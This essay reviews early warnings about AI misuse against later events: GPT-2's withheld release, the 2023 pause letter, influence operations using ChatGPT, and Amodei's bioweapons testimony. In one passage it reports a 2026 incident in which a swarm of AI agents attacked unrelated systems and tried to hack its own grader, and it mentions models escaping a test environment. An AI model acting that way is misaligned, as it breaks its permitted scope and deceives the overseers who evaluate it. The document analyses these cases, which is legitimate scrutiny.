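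For a second study the researchers replaced the human chooser with a script and had readers rate clarity, accuracy and believability. The scores, out of 10, appeared with the full model in November:

- 355 million parameters: 6.07
- 774 million parameters: 6.72
- 1.5 billion parameters: 6.91

OpenAI justified releasing the full model partly on the grounds that its text would be only slightly more convincing than that of the model already in circulation. That is reasonable, but it also means that most of the risk from convincing text, however large or small, came with the August release. In the post announcing that release, OpenAI wrote that Cornell's results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

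OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, which was too low to rely on alone. If 100 of 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written and the detector is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds, it catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 of the 9,900 posts written by people. About five in six of the flagged posts are therefore false alarms. For this reason, OpenAI thought a working system would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate, and it wanted platforms to look at other signs as well, such as how many accounts share one internet address.

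The Middlebury researchers tested misuse more directly. They fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of GPT-2 on texts from each of four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. They then checked the vocabulary and topics of the output and found that each model quickly picked up its ideology and kept to it. This showed that someone with moderate skill could make a propaganda generator in 2019, but not that any extremist had made one.

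OpenAI also looked for signs of misuse by monitoring forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. It found discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no working code, and the people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media attention after the launch, so OpenAI's press strategy may have created some of the little interest in misuse that it found.

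In November 2019, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It could not see what skilled criminals or states were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models. It acknowledged that the threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought". Critics seldom quote that line, in which OpenAI admitted within the year that it had expected trouble too early.

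### The dispute in 2019

The academics who suspected a publicity stunt thought the model was just a larger version of one that the same team had published months earlier. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, joked that every new human could also generate fake news, and asked whether we should stop making babies. Others objected that OpenAI had broken with AI researchers' usual practice of sharing their models so that colleagues could check and build on them.

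The fullest case for publishing the model was Hugh Zhang's open letter in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Restricting access is the only defence against nuclear weapons, he argued, because knowing about them won't protect anyone from fallout. But a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it, so he saw publicity as the safeguard and thought secrecy would weaken it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, but after thirty years of Photoshop, people have learned to doubt them.

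Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to misuse. In OpenAI's showpiece sample, about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the animals have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. Zhang later added a correction saying that he had linked to the wrong set of raw samples, and that the right ones were much closer in quality to the hand-picked stories. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, pointed out that fake news had never needed to be consistent, since it mostly had to repeat the headline's claim. Cornell's second study supports the reply, finding that readers who noticed mistakes in GPT-2's articles often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

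Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, took the danger more seriously than most of his colleagues. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), posted the day after the announcement, he agreed that there was no real technical leap but thought this missed the point. Ordinary people were stunned by GPT-2, and he had no doubt that somebody would use it maliciously. He compared a sudden release to publishing a software flaw before anyone can fix it.

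He was still undecided about withholding the model and concluded, "Frankly, I don't know." His doubt came from the cost of copying it. He estimated that training a copy in a month would cost about $50,000 in rented computers, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A foreign government could easily pay this to interfere in an election, but a small research group trying to build defences could not. Withholding the model would therefore allow a couple of months to prepare, but it would hold back defenders more than the most dangerous attackers.

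Cohen, of the Brown group, made much the same complaint in August. He said models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own output, so withholding them slowed the people working on countermeasures. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release "a useful experiment". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it did little good for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". He was objecting to the publicity rather than the caution, since his own institute had staged the release of Grover.

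### Clark's reassessment

In June 2024 Clark, by then at Anthropic, revisited the episode in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He asked whether any of the listed misuses had happened. "Absolutely", he answered, all of them had, but mostly with "significantly better AI systems that came out far later". He wrote that the misuses had been further off than he and his colleagues believed and, up to then, less significant. People were using AI for these purposes, he said, "but the internet still has integrity".

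He attributes the mistake partly to the team having asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, when hardly any organisation had OpenAI's skills and money. Misuse spread only when products like ChatGPT made the models easy for anybody to use. The November 2019 report had partly foreseen this. It predicted that somebody would eventually offer an easy public service for producing text in bulk and that unskilled people would abuse it, though the timing could not be predicted. The most disruptive use so far, which nobody had listed, was filling the web with low-grade text to earn money, which required no malice.

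Clark also criticizes OpenAI for naming online impersonation as a risk without any experiment to support it, though it had at least tested whether readers believed fake news articles. He suspects that withholding the model backfired because it made people want to build their own and prove OpenAI wrong. In any case, OpenAI could not have kept the technology scarce for long. He roughly estimates that training a GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) puts the 2024 cost at around $20.

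Clark is judging his own work here, and he is generous to himself when he asserts, without giving cases or counts, that every listed misuse happened. His admissions about timing and severity are more convincing because they go against him. He thinks the whole field has a poor record of predicting when harms will arrive, at what scale and how severe they will be. This concedes a lot to the critics, but less than they ask for, because he still claims that safety experts identified the right harms.

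### AI-written deception by 2026

OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models, published since early 2024, give a fairly detailed picture of AI-written propaganda. In May 2024 it described several covert influence operations, which are campaigns that hide who is behind them. One, from Israel, used AI to write articles, comments and biographies of invented people for Instagram, Facebook and X. All the operations mixed AI text with human work. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI increased their volume and improved their translations but did not solve their main problem, getting anyone to read the result.

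A year later the method was more elaborate. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that OpenAI named "Sneer Review". It produced short comments in English, Chinese and Urdu for TikTok, X, Reddit, Facebook and other sites. It often wrote both a post and the replies so that the discussion would look genuine. This activity matches the third misuse on the 2019 list almost exactly.

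OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers romance scams as well as four covert influence operations. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese operators who posed as immigrant workers, students and mothers living in the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for comments insulting a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, but the model refused to write the personal attacks.

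Few of these campaigns seem to have reached many people. Researchers grade reach on the six-level Breakout Scale. A China-linked campaign in 2026 spread the false claim that ChatGPT users' data had leaked, and OpenAI put it at level one, meaning it stayed on a single platform and showed no sign of spreading further. In August OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign built around an institute that published copied academic work and an index flattering to Russia. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it reached the low end of level three, meaning it appeared on several platforms and showed some signs of a real audience. Most of its posts still got few views.

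The exception came on 8 October 2026, when OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. It describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that hid behind people or organisations that looked independent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the Russian operation was the first OpenAI had disrupted that it rated at level five.

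The Russians ran a sham research centre in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation and meddle in politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but mainly to write reports to their own superiors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that some of their false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. Much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russia. So the operation with the widest reach relied heavily on people and only partly on AI text.

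The Iranians came closer to the first item on the 2019 list. They invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles, and one outlet had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. ChatGPT polished the articles and helped with the pitches to editors. The operators also used it to generate batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. They did best when they got past an editor and reached an outlet's existing audience, which is consistent with Nimmo's remark about distribution. OpenAI said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

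OpenAI can see only how people use its own models. It can't see what they do with models they download and run on their own computers, so the cases it reports are a minimum. It also has an interest in showing that it catches offenders early. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, covers other companies' models too. She reports that Iranian state propagandists have used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) finds that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, while their effect on public opinion remains in question.

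### Verdict by verdict

The February post did not say when the four misuses it warned of would happen, so calling them late needs some justification. Withholding a model for fear of misuse implies that the misuse would come soon, and Clark has confirmed that he and his colleagues expected this. On that reading, the main verdict is "premature".

| What OpenAI or its staff said | What happened | Verdict |
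|---|---|---|
| Models could generate misleading news articles | Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in 2025 and 2026 | Premature |
| Models could help impersonate people online | Operators forged leaked documents and invented journalists | Premature |
| Models could automate abusive or faked posts | OpenAI has reported many cases since 2024, mostly with small audiences | Premature |
| Models could automate spam and phishing | Clark wrote in 2024 that this had happened, without figures | Premature, on thinner evidence |
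| The technology could serve propaganda within one or two years (Clark) | Middlebury's models did so in 2019; OpenAI's reports of real campaigns begin in 2024 | Right about the capability, premature if he meant actual use |
| Others could reproduce GPT-2 | A group at Brown published a similar model in about six months | Right |

None of this shows that GPT-2 itself was dangerous. The full model has been free to download since November 2019, and the misuses involved its much better successors. Anyone who believed in February 2019 that GPT-2 would flood the internet with convincing lies was wrong. OpenAI also can't claim that its caution prevented the harm, because the harm still didn't occur after it dropped the precaution nine months later.

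The claim that OpenAI declared GPT-2 too dangerous to release is only slightly inaccurate as shorthand for the decision to withhold the model. It is seriously inaccurate when critics use it as an example of a failed prediction of disaster, because OpenAI didn't predict one.

As a precaution, withholding the model cost little money, and even a modest risk would justify a nine-month delay. But it could not reduce the risk much, because others could copy the model within months for $50,000 to $100,000. The delay did give Cornell and Middlebury time to run useful tests. OpenAI could have had those tests with far less publicity by giving researchers the model before telling journalists about it, and critics would then have had much less to bring up in 2026.

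## The six-month pause letter: a proposal read as a prediction

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter gives no date or probability for any harm, though some critics now treat it as a failed prediction of catastrophe.

### What the letter says

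The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter of about 600 words, opens with the claim that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The claims that follow are about the present, so readers could dispute them in 2023 without waiting for later events. According to the letter, nobody was planning for advanced AI with enough care, laboratories were in an "out-of-control race", even the builders of the latest systems could not understand, predict or reliably control them, and these systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks.

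The most alarming passage consists of questions. The drafters asked whether humanity should:

- let machines fill its information channels with propaganda and untruth
- automate away every job, even the fulfilling ones
- develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart and replace people
- risk losing control of civilisation

The questions are rhetorical, and the drafters obviously took all four possibilities seriously. But they didn't write that any would happen, and the only hint of timing is the word "eventually".

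OpenAI had recently said that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems. "Pause Giant AI Experiments" responded, "That point is now," and called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, but the letter did not explain how to verify it. If the laboratories couldn't arrange a pause quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm and public money for safety research, but set no deadline for these measures.

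Two days after the letter's launch, the Future of Life Institute explained its choice of six months in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its central hope was that companies racing one another would use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely. It said the wider reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and conceded that it might be wrong about how soon AI would rival humanity's best at almost any task.

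The pause letter does not contain the word "extinction". The extinction warning comes from a separate statement that another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published two months later. That statement, which Meyer (2023) quotes in full, is a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed the statement, including Sam Altman. The two are easy to confuse, but the statement did not ask for a pause.

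### Who signed, and what they expected

Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, and the total passed 30,000 within a year. Institute staff wrote the text after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as the heads of several non-profits. Everyone else first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Headlines focused on Musk and Wozniak, but the signatories also included the economist Daron Acemoglu, three DeepMind researchers, and the head of Stability AI, which helped create Stable Diffusion. Gary Marcus, who in 2026 dismissed the idea of extinction by 2030, signed too. A few early names were fakes, added after someone leaked the text before the launch.

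For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They emailed 143 people, heard from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read it all. Most were worried about more immediate problems, such as misinformation, better phishing emails, lost jobs, people growing attached to chatbots, and a few companies gaining too much power. They signed to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to be cautious. A few shared the letter's focus on existential risk, including James Koppel, who said he would do a lot to make even one person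 take the risks more seriously.

Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, and about a quarter of the people they approached replied, so we can't infer from it what all 30,000 signatories believed. The answers are still valuable because the signatories gave them within about three months of the letter, before anyone knew how the next models would turn out. They therefore weren't excuses for a failed prediction.

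Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the institute, is more open to that suspicion. In September 2023, as the six months ran out, he told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. He said they were in a "race to the bottom". He also told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." His main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and he counted the Senate hearings that followed as a success.

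This fits poorly with the "central hope" the institute stated in March, but the signatories' answers make Tegmark's account believable. If the organisers did not expect a pause, they made their headline demand partly to get attention, and people who felt that OpenAI had used GPT-2 for publicity can make a similar complaint about the letter.

Tegmark also gave Albergotti dates, which the letter lacks. He cited a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2026, with superintelligence (AI far beyond any human) within a year after that. He said company leaders and researchers he spoke to had moved their estimates from decades away to "two years from now, one year from now". He said he was "very humble" about timing but thought it quite likely that AGI was very close.

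The one-year and two-year estimates were too early by the institute's own standard, which was AI that competes with humanity's best at almost any task. In July 2026, Shengjia Zhao, an AI company employee commenting on the staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), still described laboratories as "very close" to such systems. Tegmark's interview is a better source than the letter for a critic who wants a dated prediction to check, though he was mostly passing on other people's numbers.

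In March 2024 the institute published its own review, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), which reported that the companies had not paused and if anything had sped up. Aguirre cited President Biden's executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit, and the European Union's AI Act as progress on regulation. But he judged that the technology had advanced faster, and he called the letter's proposals "more urgent than ever". He did not ask whether a year without a disaster should make anybody less worried. His list of the risks behind the letter also includes terrorists building biological weapons, which the letter never mentions.

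### "Nothing bad happened either"

In 2023 many critics faulted the letter for looking too far ahead. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, said the letter's focus on "hypothetical and long-term risks" distracted from regulation that people already needed. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the linguist Emily Bender, whose work the letter cites in its first footnote, agreed that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race but disputed the letter's description of what they were building.

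Later critics treat the letter as a short-term prediction. Two years later, daveshap, a writer and former AI safety advocate, wrote in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* that the pause never happened and "nothing bad happened either". In June 2026 the Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes a pause, described the letter as a call to stop "before runaway AI destroyed humanity", and observed that "humans are still around". Even Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI*, which mainly mocked the companies, changed the letter's risks that AI "can pose" into risks that ignoring the letter "would cause".

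These paraphrases are inaccurate, but there is a good argument behind them. People don't ask a whole industry to stop immediately, and governments to step in if it refuses, unless they think the next step is dangerous. The letter used the words "immediately" and "now", and it set the limit at GPT-4, the best model on the market, so the danger had to lie in whatever came after it.

Companies then built many models more powerful than GPT-4. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that in March 2024 the company's Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, or 180 times as long. Both figures are for tasks that the model gets right about half the time. If models that far beyond GPT-4 have not caused a catastrophe, drawing the line just above GPT-4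 looks like bad judgement.

The argument has three steps:

1. Whoever demands an emergency stop above GPT-4 believes that the next systems will be dangerous.
2. Nobody stopped, and companies released many such systems.
3. Nothing bad happened.

Step 1 is half right, because the drafters did think the danger was near enough to act on. But their stated reason was that nobody could predict or reliably control these systems, and they wanted developers to show that a system was safe before building it. Tegmark compared this to drug approval, where a regulator can require trials without predicting that the drug will kill anyone. The letter was therefore mainly a call for precaution. Most of the signatories who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec did not expect a catastrophe at all, so it also matters whose belief Step 1 describes.

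The critics are partly right. A demand as drastic as a six-month pause only makes sense if the next few models had more than a tiny chance of causing serious harm. Many models have since been released without a catastrophe, which is evidence that the chance was low for those models, and anyone who thought it was high in March 2023 should have lowered their estimate.

Step 2 is true. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause within days of the letter's launch. No major laboratory stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. One signatory, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, believed the letter had made companies a little more careful but admitted this was impossible to know, and Aguirre saw the opposite. So the letter's defenders can't claim that it averted anything.

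The proposal failed because the companies turned it down, mostly for competitive reasons. Their refusal is not evidence about whether the fears behind it were accurate. The critic daveshap treats the proposal as a prediction when he says that the letter's supporters thought six months would be enough to avert disaster. Within days of the letter's publication, the institute had said that the work would take longer.

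### The four concerns since 2023

Step 3 depends on what counts as bad. If "bad" means catastrophic, the step was accurate in 2025 and still is. Some of the letter's specific concerns have been borne out more than others.

OpenAI's threat reports show that the volume of AI-written propaganda has grown, but there is much less evidence that it has changed what people believe.

AI has not come close to automating away all the jobs. The Internet Governance Project put US unemployment at 4.3 percent in June 2026, after three months of strong job growth. That is reasonable evidence against a prediction of mass unemployment by then, though the letter set no date. The unemployment rate is also a crude measure, because it can stay low while employers in some trades stop hiring beginners.

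The evidence on loss of control has changed the most since daveshap wrote. Amodei describes how, in the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. This is very far from losing control of civilisation, but it is a real case of developers failing to predict or control what their system did, which the letter had named as the underlying problem three years earlier.

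The letter's description of companies racing has held up best. Bender accepted it in 2023, and the companies now say much the same. Their leaders had just endorsed a slowdown when, in September 2026, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* listed the obstacles to one: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and a White House that did not want to lose its lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI were also heading for very large stock market listings, though OpenAI had postponed its own.

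Amodei's criticism of the letter is more damaging than the observation that humans are still around. He wrote in September 2026 that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have done much with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He thought studying their dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can be usefully studied, so slowing down is now worthwhile.

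Amodei runs one of the companies that would have had to stop, but his point is a good one and counts against the timing of the pause. It is weaker against the rest of the letter, because regulators, audits and a way of tracking large computing clusters don't depend on having a capable model to study. *When AI builds itself*, from Amodei's own company, Anthropic, notes that the inspection systems behind past arms treaties took decades to build, and adds, "We don't have that long." If so, 2023 was a sensible time to begin work on verification, even if a six-month halt in training was the wrong way to do it.

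Any judgment of the letter therefore depends on how one reads it. Critics who present it as a prediction of doom within months have misdescribed it. Anyone who believed that the models soon after GPT-4 would probably bring catastrophe was wrong. If the letter implied a warning that developers would soon lose control of their systems in some serious way, it is about right to call that warning premature, given that the evidence is one incident that did little damage.

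### Later calls to slow down

The Future of Life Institute released its next big appeal, the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Instead of a pause of a set number of months, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. Extinction now appears last in a preamble's list of concerns that people have raised. At least five prominent signatories of the 2023 letter also signed the statement, including Bengio, Wozniak, Acemoglu and Russell. In Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety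 measures, which is a generous description given that the text calls for a prohibition.

In 2026 people inside AI companies took up the subject in more cautious language. Anthropic's June text, co-written by Jack Clark, argues that the world would be better off with a way to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI development. Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, each able to check on the others, and someone to settle in advance what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. The Internet Governance Project replied that the hard part is getting rival states to commit to such a system, not knowing what it needs.

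In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Stan (2026) reported the early number of signatories in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The total later reached 1,171 and included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The letter came out shortly after reports that OpenAI models had escaped from their test environment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

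| Date | Who | What they asked for | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | A pause in training systems above GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A prohibition on superintelligence | When scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | An option to slow or pause, if rivals verifiably do the same | To be agreed in advance |
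| July 2026 | Company employees | Tools for slowing automated AI research | No slowdown requested yet |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Slower gains in capability, with outside evaluators inside companies | No date; he hopes for an extra year or two |

The newer texts no longer include a fixed period, which many readers had taken for a deadline. "Pace" has largely replaced "pause", and Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. The threshold has also moved from the next model after GPT-4 to superintelligence, or to AI that builds its own successors. Critics will find these texts harder to misquote but also harder to test, because an ordinary product launch can no longer count against the signatories. Some politicians still want a pause, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who has been working on a bill to force one.

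The reception has changed more than the wording. On 12 September 2026, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours of its publication. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, found Musk's support especially surprising because he "had pointedly not joined previous industry-wide calls for any kind of slowdown". In fact, Musk signed the 2023 pause letter, and his name is fourth on the institute's list of prominent signatories.

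In 2023 the companies could not agree to stop. Nine days after the endorsements, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on an antitrust suit accusing them of agreeing to slow down, at the possible expense of paying subscribers. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei had moved on to proposing principles for legislation.

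Unlike the pause letter, his September essay also gives a timeframe for a specific harm. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no probability, and he made the warning conditional on AI continuing to improve at its current speed. The 12 months end in September 2027. If the internet is still working normally then, critics will have a much better quotation than anything in the 2023 letter, though they would need to include the word "could" to represent his claim accurately.

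## What was predicted about AI and bioweapons

The best-known warnings about AI and biological weapons do not give a date for an attack. Dario Amodei's Senate testimony gave a window of two to three years, which closed in July 2026, but it was about what AI systems would be able to do. Judging his warning and how people reported it requires separating three claims that both sides often merge.

### Capability, uplift and attack

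- Capability: a model has the relevant knowledge. It can, for instance, answer hard questions about laboratory work.
- Uplift: people with the model get further than similar people without it.
- Event: somebody carries out an attack with the model's help.

A model can contain information about bioweapons without making its users any more able to build one, for instance if they lack the practical skill to apply it. Even if a model does make them much more able, an attack may not follow, because very few people want to start an epidemic.

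Whether an attack has happened is a poor test of warnings that AI makes biological attacks more likely, because such attacks are so rare. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a study in which biological agents accounted for 0.02 percent of terrorist attacks in history. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a large biological attack is 1 percent a year without AI and 3 percent if AI triples it. The chance of three years without an attack is then 97 percent if AI has no effect and 91 percent if it triples the risk. Three years without an attack should therefore lower a person's odds that AI tripled the risk by only about 6 percent.

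An attack would not prove that AI had made the attacker more capable, either. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the sender was a microbiologist who had worked at the Army's own biodefence laboratory. An expert like that would need little help from a chatbot, and the 2023 warnings were mostly about people without such training.

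### Amodei's testimony

Amodei appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he sorted the risks of AI by date. Bias and misinformation were already here, and machines that escape human control lay further off. Two to three years away he placed the misuse of AI for science, above all biology. He reasoned as follows:

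1. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks.
2. Anthropic had spent six months studying the matter with biosecurity experts, and found that current models could supply some of this knowledge, but "incompletely and unreliably".
3. AI systems were improving quickly and predictably.
4. In two to three years there was therefore "a substantial risk" that they would "be able to fill in all the missing pieces", but only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".
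5. This could give many more people the technical capability for a large-scale attack.

Amodei described the six-month study only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. Withholding details is understandable given the subject, but it left outsiders with little to check.

He explained his case for rapid progress more openly. He measured the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, he wrote, while speed doubled every one to two years and efficiency doubled every year. Combined, these rates multiply power by roughly 6 to 20 each year, which amounts to a 32-fold increase after two years at the slow rate and an 8,000-fold increase after three years at the fast rate. This was a good reason to expect much better models by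 2026, but it did not show which steps in biology they would master. Knowing how to carry out a laboratory procedure also falls some way short of being able to do it.

His spoken statement was stronger than the written one. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he kept the words "substantial risk" but left out the condition about guardrails. He also spoke of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", while his written statement said only that more people might have the technical capability.

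He became firmer as the afternoon went on. He told the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, that the biological risks were "likely to come in two to three years" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Asked for recommendations near the end, he said he wanted Congress to act fast and "would really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024." If there were no restraints on AI systems by then, he added, "we're going to have a really bad time."

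"Likely" is a stronger word than "substantial", but he applied it to the risk, which could exist without an attack ever happening. The phrase "really bad time" came closest to predicting an event, but it is far too vague to score. The written text is a better guide to his considered view, because people speak loosely when they answer questions. Still, a critic may fairly quote the spoken answers, since he gave them under oath.

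### The condition about guardrails

Amodei did not define "appropriate". He said in his written testimony that Anthropic had already trained its model to resist harmful biology questions and had built systems to catch users who broke its rules. He also doubted that careful companies could solve the problem alone, because somebody could steal a model, build one from scratch or adapt a powerful open one. If any guardrails count, Anthropic had already dealt with the danger in its own product when he testified, but the condition is very hard to meet if it requires good guardrails on every capable model in the world.

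This makes it easy for his defenders to say that the warning is untested, because AI companies have added many more safeguards since 2023. That is a reasonable reply when the claim is about what members of the public can do with a commercial chatbot.

Part of the warning can still be tested, though, because a company can evaluate a model before it adds the safeguards, or with them switched off, and such a model meets Amodei's condition exactly. If even unrestricted models could not fill in the missing pieces by July 2026, the risk he described did not materialise, and guardrails were not the reason. How much that would count against him depends on what he meant by "substantial", which he never quantified.

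### How others reported it

Blumenthal was already simplifying the prediction before Amodei spoke. In his opening remarks, he said that several of the witnesses had "put the timeline at 2 years" for the most severe biological dangers, and that it might be shorter. Later he suggested that all three witnesses agreed superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away, and linked it to viruses and pandemics. Bengio replied that it could take a few years, but also a couple of decades.

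News reports that week differed a good deal:

- IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, in an Indianapolis business newspaper, has Amodei fearing that AI could be used to create bioweapons "in as little as two years". The article gives the full range of two or three years further down, but neither the "substantial risk" nor the condition.
- The Washington Times (2023) turned the risk into a certainty, writing that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons".
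- Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) has AI "much closer than anticipated" to helping produce weapons of mass destruction, with no date.
- Fox News quoted his spoken sentence in full, "substantial risk" included.

Bartz (2023) reported for Reuters, in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, that by Amodei's own account AI could not yet help build a biological weapon, a point most other reports left out or buried. But her main quotation carelessly joins words from two separate sentences in the official record. It omits both his date and the phrase "substantial risk", so he appears to describe attacks by "many more actors" as a grave threat.

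"In as little as two years" is a fair summary of the lower end of his range, and the word "could" is included. People who repeat only that phrase will put the deadline at July 2025, a year too early, and look for a weapon, when he was talking about what models could do.

Amodei left out the condition when he spoke at the hearing, so reporters who relied on his spoken remarks aren't to blame for omitting it. A critic relying on the 2023 news reports could misdescribe the warning in good faith.

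### Other warnings of 2023

Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, had raised the subject with the Senate in March. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), he named "the design of advanced biological weapons" among the grave challenges for which the country was unprepared. He wanted more money for biodefence because AI might help to design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature". In April he told another Senate committee that new cyberweapons and bioweapons without reliable defences were what "keeps me up at night" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He did not predict a specific event or give a date or probability on either occasion.

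Amodei cited Matheny's March testimony as raising similar concerns, but Matheny feared new weapons worse than anything in nature, while Amodei feared that many more people would be able to make a weapon. A trial in which novices fail at laboratory work would be evidence against Amodei's warning but would have little bearing on Matheny's.

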